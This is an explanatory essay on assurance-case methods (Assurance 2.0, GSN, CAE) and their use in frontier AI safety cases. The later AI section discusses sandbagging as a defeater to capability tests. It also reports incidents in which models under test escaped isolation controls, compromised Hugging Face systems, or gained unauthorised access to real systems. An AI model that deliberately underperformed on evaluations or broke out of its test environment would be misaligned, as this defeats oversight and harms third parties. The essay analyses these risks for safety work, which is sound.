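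Bloomfield and Rushby handle severity separately, with a tool that lets people label each active defeater as significant, minor or negligible. Developers must eliminate or mitigate the significant ones. Minor ones may be acceptable in small numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 might be tolerable but not 100. Negligible ones pose little risk even together. A team can use these labels to decide what to investigate first. It may also accept a minor or negligible defeater as a residual risk, and that defeater then no longer affects the top claim.

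Doubt does not spread downwards. If a reviewer rejects the definition of "OK" near the top of the light's case, all the claims below it keep their values, although they may now be about the wrong property. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this objection but see no rule for downward spread that everyone would accept. They regard the values as a guide to where people should look. If the definition at the top of a diagram is disputed, the team should therefore settle it before collecting more evidence, even if the claims at the bottom are true.

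### Other ways to spread defeat

GSN has no fixed rules of this kind. SCSC leaves experts to judge whether a defeated node affects the nodes around it, and recommends recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. SCSC expects authors to respond to a strong challenge more often by redrawing the argument.

In one of SCSC's examples, three subgoals support a goal, and counter-evidence defeats one of them. SCSC suggests the subgoals might be about the product, the development process and experience in the field. If the argument from experience fails, an expert may decide that the other two still support the goal, but less strongly. Under Assurance 2.0, the parent claim would be unsupported until the author removed the failed subclaim and justified the step again without it.

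The expert's answer is more informative, because none of the three values means "weaker but still good enough". It is also harder to check. The author asserted that three subgoals together were sufficient, and the expert now asserts that two are. Two experts could reasonably disagree about this, and the diagram would not show why. In SCSC's other example, a strategy is defeated but the experts still believe the goal above it is true. They leave the goal without a cross, although nothing now supports it, and someone has to resolve this in the final version. In Assurance 2.0 the goal would be marked "unsupported", which is clearer.

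The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung took a more abstract approach in 1995. Dung treated each argument as a single point in a network, with an arrow wherever one argument attacks another. In a later version of the idea, each argument gets one of three labels:

- in (accepted), if every argument that attacks it is out;
- out (rejected), if at least one argument that attacks it is in;
- undecided, in all other cases.

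Suppose argument A is "The bulb will give light for years because it works today", B is "Bulbs that work today soon wear out", and C is "This bulb is an LED". C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C is in. B is therefore out, which leaves A in. Similarly, a refuted defeater in Assurance 2.0 stops affecting its target.

Dung's rules and Assurance 2.0 treat an unanswered objection differently. Under Dung's rules, without C, nothing attacks B, so B is in and A, which B attacks, is out. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt that nobody has investigated does not count as true, and its target becomes unsupported, not false. When two arguments attack each other, Dung's rules allow either one to be in while the other is out, or both to be undecided.

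Dung's method identifies which arguments survive when people disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby found no direct use for it because they want to know how much of an unfinished case a defeater calls into question. Dung's points also have no internal structure, so the labels cannot show which subclaim of an argument is in doubt. Astah GSN, a commercial tool for drawing cases, offers a related approach that weighs arguments for and against a claim.

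### The rules as a logic program

A logic program is a list of facts and rules from which a computer works out what it can prove. Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules for s(CASP), a system that can run such programs. Following their scheme, the main step in the light's case would be:

```
light_ok :- bulb_ok, switch_ok, wiring_ok, only_three_parts.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The sideclaim has a defeater, so its rule needs an extra condition:

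```
only_three_parts :- parts_review, -parts_may_fail.
```

Here `parts_review` stands for the support beneath the sideclaim. The minus sign means the computer has to prove the claim false, and failing to prove it true is not enough. If nobody has investigated the defeater, the program contains nothing about `parts_may_fail`, so the computer cannot prove it false and therefore cannot prove `only_three_parts` or `light_ok`. A claim is unsupported when the computer can prove neither the claim nor its negation.

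An exact defeater takes two rules, one for each direction:

```
bulb_wears_out  :- -bulb_long_life.
-bulb_wears_out :-  bulb_long_life.
```

Writing the rules out in this form also shows what the eliminative argument lacks. One more line would allow it to close:

```
-light_faulty :- -bulb_faulty, -switch_faulty, -wiring_faulty,
                 fault_list_complete.
```

Bloomfield and colleagues think that the original rules would be easy to build directly into their tool, Clarissa/ASCE, but that a logic program allows further automatic analysis. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes such analysis of cases drawn in ASCE, using s(CASP) as the reasoning engine.

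It is less clear how much of this the tool does by itself. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that the tool did not yet support refutational reasoning, the part of the method that uses "false". In the same month, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the tool's validity plugin could assess cases with defeaters using the method described here, and they repeated this in August 2025. Both statements can be true only if the plugin handled some of the rules but not others.

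Bloomfield and Rushby's current web page lists support for defeaters, residual doubts and logical assessment, but does not mention "false" values. It also describes a feature that uses a large language model to translate claims into logic so that s(CASP) can check them for inconsistencies and gaps. Adelard's datasheet for ASCE 5.1 describes how authors and reviewers add defeater nodes, write out the challenge, and then change the case or dispute the objection. Before relying on the software to close a negative argument, a team could draw the light example with three refuted faults and see whether the top claim becomes true.

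## Comment nodes, subcase nodes and the line between logic and dialogue

Claims, argument nodes and evidence nodes form the steps of an Assurance 2.0 argument. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a case may contain assumptions, comments, defeaters and subcase nodes, and that some of these serve "dialectical rather than logical purposes". A node with a dialectical purpose is part of the discussion about the case, like an objection or a reply. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say which nodes these are, but their rules for assessing claims are precise enough to determine which purpose each node serves.

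### The deletion test

One way to sort them is to take a case that is otherwise finished, delete one node, and see whether the value of the top claim changes. If it does, the node was doing logical work. The steps around the node have to stay as they were, so a step that relied on a deleted claim still needs it. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, the results are:

| Node to delete | Top claim before | Top claim after |
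|---|---|---|
| Comment | True | True |
| Refuted exploratory defeater, with its subcase | True | True |
| Defeater marked "addressed" | True | True |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | True | True |
| Active exploratory defeater | Unsupported | True |
| Refuted exact defeater that supports a claim | True | Unsupported |
| Assumption | True | Unsupported |
| Subcase node for a finished argument | True | Unsupported |
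| Subcase node for unfinished work | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A person has to make sure that the surrounding steps stay the same, because the software would not detect a change. If an author removes the box "The switch is OK" from the case for the electric light, two true subclaims and a true sideclaim remain, so the software still assesses "The light is OK" as true. The sideclaim would still mention the switch, but the software does not analyze its wording. An author could even get an unsupported top claim assessed as true by deleting the only subclaim that lacks support.

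Active defeaters are harder to classify than the table suggests. A reviewer could change "The test certificate is for the flat upstairs" to "I dislike this box", and the top claim would still be unsupported. The defeater's presence therefore affects the logic, but its content matters only to the people discussing the case. An exact defeater, by contrast, is a step in the argument, so deleting it usually leaves the claim it supported with no node beneath it.

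A node can fail the test and still be important. Deleting a residual risk node does not change any values, but the person deciding whether to put the system into service would probably want to read it first.

### Comments in ASCE

Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, the announcement of a new version of its tool, describes a comment node and a "comments on" link that connects it to another node. Users usually reply in the comment's own text and can then mark the comment as addressed. They can hide all comments or only the addressed ones, in the whole diagram or in one branch, and hidden comments stay in the file. Adelard's 2022 datasheet, *ASCE*, lists this feature for CAE cases that use the tool's Assurance 2.0 format. For GSN diagrams, Adelard now lists a separate feature called notes.

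A reviewer who is worried about the wiring can therefore write the same sentence in a comment or in a defeater. A comment has no effect on the assessment, so the developers could finish the case without answering it, whereas a defeater makes the top claim unsupported until someone deals with it. A comment seems right for a question about wording or a request for a clearer diagram, but not for an objection that could change the decision.

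The boundary is also easy to cross in the other direction. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fully refuting a defeater can be tedious. Once developers are satisfied that it is wrong, they may leave the refutation incomplete, write an explanation, and manually mark the defeater as addressed. This is sensible for a trivial objection, but one change of status can then make the top claim true without any new evidence. A reviewer should therefore read the explanations attached to addressed defeaters, particularly those marked shortly before a deadline.

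### Keeping old challenges

A record of old challenges lets later reviewers with the same doubts find the answers. Keeping one is simple if an objection was mistaken, since the argument it challenged is still there. It is also fairly simple if the objection revealed a missing assumption. Suppose a reviewer objects that the light will not work without mains power. The author can add the assumption that the building has mains power and leave the rest of the case unchanged. The new assumption is then part of the argument's logic, and the old objection remains only as commentary. For larger revisions, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that reviewers might need the original case with its defeaters, followed by a branch to the revised one.

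Old challenges also take up space. The original step in the light's case had five claims. The objection that the parts might soon fail added seven claims, counting the defeaters, and an evidence node. A case with dozens of such objections would be very hard to read if they were all visible.

People also disagree about whether reviewers should see these defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", a brief being a lawyer's written argument for one side. Some people also think that evaluators should review the finished argument independently of its developers. But evaluators may want to know whether the developers considered other points of view, and whether anyone has answered their own doubts. ASCE can hide or reveal defeaters, so a team does not have to settle this disagreement. Reviewers who start with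 a long list of answered objections may assume that the list is complete, so they could first read the case with the defeaters hidden, write down any doubts, and then reveal the defeaters to compare.

SCSC lets GSN authors choose how to present challenges they have dealt with. They can keep these challenges in the final diagram, in an earlier version under version control, in a separate module or on a graphical layer that readers can switch off. They can also attach a context node that refers to the challenges.

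### Links inside the text

Each node in ASCE can have formatted text, images and links to evidence, and Adelard recommends using these to keep the diagram succinct. In the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, this text can also contain links to other nodes. Bloomfield and Rushby say these links serve a narrative purpose, so they do not count in the logical or probabilistic assessment. The tool can display them in grey, with the arrows reversed to distinguish them from logical links.

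The example is an autonomous drone. The main argument is that the drone is functionally safe, and a secondary argument is that it complies with the standard F3269-17. The text of the compliance claim contains a table of the standard's objectives, each with a link to the node in the main argument where the developers have already shown that the drone meets it. The case's author therefore does not have to repeat large parts of it.

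Embedded links fail the deletion test, although the compliance claim does depend on the nodes they point to. If one of those nodes loses its support because a test report turns out to be for the wrong version of the software, the problem will show in the main argument, but the assurance case tool will not pass it along the embedded link to the compliance claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly deal with this by turning each objective that the drone does not yet meet into a defeater. The compliance claim then cannot be true until someone has satisfied all the objectives and replaced the defeaters with positive claims. This works for gaps the author knows about. If the drone stops meeting an objective, someone has to notice and add a defeater.

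### Three uses of a subcase node

A subcase node stands for an argument not shown in the diagram. It may mark unfinished work, refer to a separate argument, or represent a particular use of a reusable template. Suppose "The wiring is OK" has a subcase node beneath it. If nobody has written the argument for the wiring, the claim is unsupported with or without the node, which serves only as a reminder. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool does not require such a reminder, because a claim with nothing beneath it already shows that the branch is incomplete.

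If the electrician's company has a finished argument in another file, the node passes on the value of that argument's top claim. If that value is true, "The wiring is OK" is also true, and deleting the node would leave that claim unsupported. The same shape can therefore start as a reminder and later become an essential part of the logic.

GSN uses different symbols for these situations:

| What the author wants to show | GSN |
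|---|---|
| The argument is still to come | Hollow diamond under the goal |
| A particular claim in another module provides the support | Away goal |
| The whole argument in another module provides the support | Module reference |
| Another module will provide the support, under an agreement to be specified | "To be supported by contract" symbol |
| The argument follows a reusable template | Template with a table of details |

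A module is a part of the argument that people can write and manage separately. An away goal repeats a claim from another module word for word and names that module. The author may not add support beneath it, because the support belongs in the claim's original module. Without this rule, the same claim could have different arguments in two modules, and a correction to one might never reach the other. The only exception is inside a contract module, which connects goals that need support to goals in other modules that provide it.

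SCSC also treats an away goal as a statement about context. Whoever draws one asserts that the conditions attached to the claim in its own module are consistent with those where it is now used. For example, a goal may require a property to hold seven days a week, while the supporting module covers only Monday to Friday. The supporting argument may be good for weekdays, but the contract between the modules is not valid. SCSC warns that other mismatches are harder to spot, such as a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the one in the real system.

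A subcase node in Assurance 2.0 has the same weakness, because a value of "true" does not include the conditions under which the separate argument holds. The author has to state them in the claim or in a sideclaim. GSN requires an explicit check but has no rule for passing a value between modules, so a reader who sees an away goal has to find out whether the other module supports it.

A supplier can also use modules to protect its intellectual property by publishing only selected goals and the relevant context. The company that buys the component can then match the published goals to its own but cannot inspect the reasoning behind them.

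Modules are also difficult to version-control. If every module names the exact version of each module it relies on, changing one forces changes to the others, and modules that support each other could keep triggering revisions to one another. SCSC recommends considering a separate document that lists which versions belong together.

### Expanding a template or referring to it

In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is a body of technical knowledge, with its own justification, that an argument can cite. An example is the explanation of why a certain kind of test coverage rules out unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby say a theory may include a template, which is a generic subcase with gaps to fill in. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* defines a theory more narrowly, as the reusable template itself. The broader definition allows two arguments with different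 structures to rely on the same theory.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a template for requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from the engineering company Honeywell. Its top claim is "requirements for $x$ are correct". An author who uses the template for the safety monitor of a small drone replaces $x$ with the monitor's name throughout. One sideclaim is that the requirements for $x$ are written in CLEAR. Bloomfield and Rushby would make this a precondition, so that authors check that the template applies before they develop the argument.

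The author can expand the completed template in place, so that all its nodes appear in the diagram, or draw one subcase node that refers to it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the first option to a macro, which copies a block of code into every place that needs it, and the second to a subroutine, a single block of code that the program refers to.

Expanding a template can add many more nodes than referring to it. Suppose a building has 40 lights and the template for a light contains 12 nodes. Expanding the template for every light adds 480 nodes, while referring to it adds 52, made up of 40 subcase nodes and one copy of the template. Expansion lets a reviewer attach a defeater to the wiring of one light. Reference makes it easier to correct an error in the template, but that error may affect all 40 lights.

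In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby also use the comparison to describe what a template contains. Their templates include the written justifications and the theory behind them, so experts can review a template in advance. In other tools, they say, a template is only a piece of diagram, and someone has to justify each copy along with the rest of the case. Once experts have approved the templates, reviewers can concentrate on which theories the author chose and how they fit together. The author must still show where each theory came from, that it suits the system, and that the evidence is relevant and strong enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that industry committees might standardise some theories. That would avoid much repeated work, though a mistake in a standard theory could affect many cases.

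GSN normally requires authors to fill in every gap before they deliver an argument, but SCSC allows an exception: they can deliver the argument as a template with a table of the details to insert. In one example, about software that controls an aircraft's fuel, the table lists two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion, with three ways the software could contribute to the first and two ways it could contribute to the second. A reader can check five rows instead of five nearly identical branches. However, SCSC warns that a blank cell may mean that an item does not apply or that the author forgot it.

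### What belongs in the case for Tim's driving

Holloway's example of the teenage driver shows how to decide what to leave out of the diagram. To judge whether Holloway's four topics are enough to show that Tim is a safe driver, Jon's father would need statistics on young men's driving and a discussion of the risk factors. Bloomfield and Rushby think this material would overwhelm the argument if the author included it in full. They would put it in a theory that specialists write and review, and refer to the theory in the justification. The case might then look like this:

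```
                 Tim is a safe driver
                          ^
                          |
                    Substitution  <-----  SIDECLAIMS
                 (cites the theory)       The theory is credible
                          ^               The theory applies to Tim
                          |
           Tim meets the theory's conditions
                          ^
                          |
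                    Decomposition
             ^        ^         ^         ^
             |        |         |         |
           Legally    No       Good     Nothing
           allowed  accident reputation unusual in
           to drive                     Tim's life
```

Facts about Tim stay in the diagram, and general facts about young drivers go into the theory. The diagram also keeps the reasons for trusting the theory, such as who wrote it, who reviewed it and where people have used it. Further theories or evidence would cover Tim's car and the route to the game. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the option of treating the topics as hazards that young male drivers pose. A hazard analysis outside the diagram would then identify them, and its results would enter the argument as evidence.

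This makes the diagram shorter and lets specialists update the theory without redrawing Tim's case. Holloway's version is easier for the father to question because it includes more of the reasoning. When the theory is kept elsewhere, he has to read it or trust its reviewers, and think carefully about whether it applies. A theory based on young men driving alone, for instance, might not cover a journey with Jon in the car.

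If someone applies the deletion test by removing the reference to the theory from the justification, the software still assesses "Tim is a safe driver" as true, because it accepts every justification until a defeater challenges it. Yet only the theory explained why four topics are enough. If the father notices that the theory is missing, or that it covers only young men driving alone, he should attach a defeater to the substitution. The top claim will then be unsupported until someone answers the defeater.

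## The nodes at work in safety cases for advanced AI models

An AI model may fail a hacking test for at least three reasons: it cannot hack, the test is unlike real hacking, or the testers did not get the model to show what it can do. Only the first reason supports a claim of safety. Testers cannot tell which reason applies by looking inside the model, because people do not understand its inner workings well enough.

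*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) used CAE to set out what a developer would have to show to make an inability argument, which is an argument that a system could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had sketched a simpler inability argument a month earlier. The template no longer applies to the leading models of 2026, because they have the hacking ability that it requires a model to lack.

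### One branch of the cyber template

The drawing shows one branch, from the top claim to the evidence, with the wording shortened and the neighbouring claims at each level left out.

```
C1.1  Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
  ^
  |     split by kind of attack      <--- SIDECLAIM C2.x
  |
C2.1  It would not uplift attackers who use conventional
      attacks, even without safeguards
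  ^
  |     split by risk model          <--- SIDECLAIM C3.x
  |
C3.1  It cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and
      exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure
  ^
  |     replaced by proxy tasks      <--- SIDECLAIM C4.x
  |
C4.1  It stays below the threshold on a set of flaw-finding tasks
  ^
  |     split by test setup          <--- SIDECLAIM C6.x
  |
C6.1  It does so in automated tests with human oversight
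  ^
  |     replaced by a test result    <--- SIDECLAIM C7.x
  |
C7.1  It did not score above the apprentice baseline in that test
  ^
  |
E7.1  The result, confirmed by a second review
```

The first step separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Testers can try conventional attacks, but they can't test a model on attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer therefore has to show that it would notice them after release, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. This part of the case depends on the developer's response rather than on inability, so it fails if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because nobody can then withdraw every copy.

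A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. "Uplift" means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled class. The technical non-expert in C3.1 might be a data analyst with several weeks to spare and a budget of up to $1,000. The next class up is the cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test, at minimum, the risk models that require the least skill, on the grounds that a system that cannot help with these attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

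Proxy tasks replace attacks on real infrastructure. In the template, these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search.

C7.1 is a measured claim, and the claims above it are interpretations of the score. The wording of C7.1 leaves a small gap, because the claim is true of a system that scores exactly at the apprentice baseline. Such a system has not scored above the baseline, but it has performed like an apprentice. The wording should be "scored below" the baseline.

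### The sideclaims and how they could fail

Each step in the branch depends on a sideclaim, and each sideclaim has at least one plausible defeater.

| Sideclaim | What it has to establish | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| C2.x | Every attack is either conventional or novel | A published method that no attacker has used yet is neither |
| C3.x | The developer chose the right risk models | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
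| C4.x | The tasks and thresholds predict real ability | Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the system does badly |
| C6.x | The test setups cover the ways attackers would use the system | An attacker may build tools around the model that no tester tried |
| C7.x | The testers drew out the system's full ability | An attacker may have better training data, such as a private database of flaws |

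Goemans and colleagues list defeaters for C3.x, C4.x and C7.x but none for C2.x or C6.x. They leave sideclaim C2.x as an assumption because they consider conventional and novel attacks "opposites", which would make the sideclaim true by logic. Their definitions don't support this, because a technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used is neither conventional (well understood and currently observed) nor novel (currently unknown). Defining novel attacks as all those that are not conventional would repair the sideclaim, but the monitoring would then have to cover more.

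C7.x matters most, because without it a low score means little. Goemans and colleagues say it could fail because the testers may not have tried hard enough or because the system may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. To address the first problem, testers should keep improving the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and train the model further on worked examples until the gains shrink. This training also helps against sandbagging, which seemed very unlikely in the models that existed in 2024.

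In mid-2026, AISI reported another way for testers to fall short. Standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent may use, and raising the limit changes how difficult a task the agent can solve. A low score under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can afford more computation. The risk model at least gives a basis for setting the limit, since the attacker in C3.1 has up to $1,000 to spend.

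The template contains eight defeaters and resolves none of them. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim would be unsupported even if every test result were favourable. Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept, so this is not a fault, but a developer would have to resolve the defeaters as well as fill in the scores to complete the case.

### What happened to the claim of inability

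C7.1, at the bottom of the branch, was the first claim to fail. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. An apprentice has less than a year of experience in AISI's definition and one to three years in the template's. An expert is far above both, so C7.1 is false for a model that can complete expert-level tasks.

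Proxy tasks have also become less necessary because models now find flaws in real software. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says defenders used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used programs. An attacker could use the same ability against those programs.

The template's definition of uplift is also dated. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes actual misuse of Claude, judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Someone who uses a model to attack a thousand targets instead of ten may still have only an apprentice's skill, and in that case the attacks would not count as uplift under the template. Goemans and colleagues recognized this limitation and listed larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further work.

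Developers and governments no longer treat inability as the default. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that, in December 2025, OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and was relying on layers of safeguards. The US government later asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its Astra model neared the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned run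 of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

The breach in Constantin's title exposes a problem with the top claim. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that while the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected the test environment to the internet. C1.1 is about deploying a system, so it could have been true of all these models, because the harm came from testing them.

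A developer with a model of this kind would have to replace most of the branch, roughly as follows.

| Node | Claim in the template | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Training, testing and deploying it pose no unacceptable cyber risk |
| C2.1 | It would not uplift attackers, even without safeguards | The safeguards stop it giving attackers unacceptable help |
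| C3.1 | It cannot uplift a technical non-expert | A technical non-expert cannot get such help past the safeguards |
| C4.1 | It does badly on hacking tasks | Testers playing the attacker fail to get help with those tasks |
| C7.1 | It scored no higher than an apprentice | The testers succeeded in no more than a stated share of attempts |
| C7.x | Testers drew out its full ability | Testers tried as hard to defeat the safeguards as attackers would |

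The wider top claim also needs a new branch to show that the test environment contains the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. An author could turn the three stages into three subclaims. The list of attackers and targets can stay, but the earlier difficulty with C7.x remains, because testers who fail to defeat a safeguard may not have thought of the trick that works.

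### How confident could anyone be?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, applied Assurance 2.0 to the template. They concentrated on novel attacks and filled in the details with invented figures. One claim is that the developer will detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days:

```
Detection and shutdown take at most 7 days                0.17
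 |
 |-- Monitoring detects every novel attack in 1 day       0.6 × 0.8
 |-- The team updates the safety case in 5 days           0.9 × 0.9
 |-- The team takes the system offline in 1 day           0.8 × 0.7
 |-- SIDECLAIM: there is no delay between the stages      0.8
```

The first number in each pair is confidence in the subclaim given its evidence, and the second is confidence in the sideclaim of that step. Multiplying all seven numbers gives a confidence of about 17%. Adding the doubts instead gives 1.5, so the lower limit on confidence by that method is zero. To reach 95% confidence in this fragment alone, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items.

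Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such figures. One item is whether managers would switch off a profitable system within a day. A successful drill is some evidence that they would, but signs that people ignore the protocol under pressure count as a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules would help only a little, because all three stages have to succeed and an assessor would still multiply the stages' figures. The result would be higher to the extent that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

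Barrett and colleagues also needed a source for the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting website.

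They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and get round the extra training, received 19%. The answers varied little when they repeated the process ten times, so the estimates are reproducible, as Barrett and colleagues wanted. But the panel's fifty copies of one model probably share blind spots. It is also suspicious that seven doubts, ranging from secret attacks to biased evaluators, received such similar estimates.

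A team with many defeaters has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues deal first with those that threaten the logic of the argument or would force large changes. They score the rest by adding the probability that the defeater holds to the confidence gained by refuting it, then dividing by the effort required:

```
Attacks may go unnoticed for weeks     (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6  =  1.38
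Managers may ignore the protocol       (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8  =  0.85
```

Adding the factors is a weakness, because the first defeater would still score 1.25 and come first even if refuting it made no difference to confidence. Multiplying probability by impact would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues do let teams weight the factors and advise them to check how much the weights matter.

If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk before accepting it. Barrett and colleagues found no good way to do this for attacks of an unknown nature, because nobody can say how likely or how harmful they would be. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each attack.

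They nevertheless recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0, mainly because assessing confidence improves the case. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as absolute values. They also call for standard guidelines on assessing confidence in AI safety cases, and for reviewers from outside the company to search for defeaters.

### Numbered claims and prose

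The risk reports that companies now publish are closer to structured prose than to CAE or GSN. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section called "Claims and core argument" and uses eight numbered claims as headings, some with numbered subclaims, but it has no matching headings for argument steps or evidence items. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 also number their claims. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is organised by threat model, method and evidence instead.

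This format leaves out a condition that would justify Claim 3 of the August report. The claim is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, roughly a harmful tendency that affects a model's behaviour in general, is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. None of the four uses a stronger term than "unlikely", and two use only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion makes sense if the four subclaims are largely independent. In Assurance 2.0 that condition would be a sideclaim with its own support, but no numbered claim in the report states it. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", does resemble a sideclaim, since it has the same role as C3.x in the cyber template.

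Readers have had to work out the argument's structure for themselves. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, breaks the overall risk into factors and matches all but one to a numbered claim. The gap may be harmless if Anthropic cautiously treats that factor as certain, but a diagram would have shown the missing claim as an empty box.

The August report is not a successor to the cyber template either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that its core threat models leave out cyber risk. Its misalignment section did receive the kind of outside scrutiny that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They relied only on the company's internal report and describe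 their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers made no redactions and changed no conclusions.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines concern what the documents should cover. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, the training team must answer it, and any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run. The dissenting report works much like a set of defeaters, although each objection need not target a particular claim.

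Explicit nodes remain more common in research. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, catalogues kinds of claim, argument and evidence for authors to choose from. Pressure for more formal cases may come from outside the companies. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

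### Does the notation suit AI?

Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect case makes developers reason more carefully and shows where people disagree. In 2024, AISI pointed out that GSN and CAE can also handle incomplete arguments and ones that combine a structured top level with unstructured parts. What happened to the template gives these views some support, because when models improved, anyone with the diagram could see which claims had failed and which parts of the argument were still usable.

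The main objection to these safety cases is that they may be incomplete. An electrician can list the parts of a light, but people can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything, and its developers do not fully know what it can do. Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. OpenAI also doubts that cases for AI can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold partly because it would suggest a rigour that does not yet exist. A neat diagram could give the same impression and hide what the case leaves out. Barrett and colleagues also sometimes struggled to work out exactly what the template's claims meant.

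The completeness objection is serious, but it applies equally to prose: Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient would be just as hard to prove in a diagram. Upkeep may be a better reason for companies to avoid diagrams. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that in other industries a safety case is used from the start of development until the system is retired. The cyber template's central claim was out of date within about a year, and a company that releases several models a year would have to keep redrawing its case. Numbered claims in prose are easier to revise. A company that prefers them could still add the most important missing nodes. It could start by stating a sideclaim, in a separate sentence, wherever it draws a strong conclusion from several weak reasons.

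## What reviewers and software find when they check the diagrams

Writing down a missing sideclaim helps only if somebody then reads it critically. SCSC describes a review in four steps, in order of difficulty, with an audit of the evidence afterwards:

1. Work out what the argument is.
2. Check its form, for example for circular arguments, claims without support and evidence attached to nothing.
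3. Check whether the author has explained each step well enough for a reader to follow it.
4. Look for reasons why the argument might fail.

Reviewers too often get stuck on the first step, digging the argument out of the documents, which SCSC calls "industrial archaeology". Their comments are then mostly about presentation. A GSN diagram should make this step quick. Software may be able to do some of the second step, but the later steps take more thought and more knowledge of the system.

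### Common errors and their repairs

The table lists the main errors that SCSC warns authors about. The essay about the press and the strategy about the light are invented examples, and the others are SCSC's own.

| Error | Faulty node or step | Repair | Would a check of form catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in the box | Goal: "The press is safe because a cage covers the belts, the operators have had training and the inspectors found no faults" | One goal for each claim, each with its own support | Often, from the length and the number of verbs |
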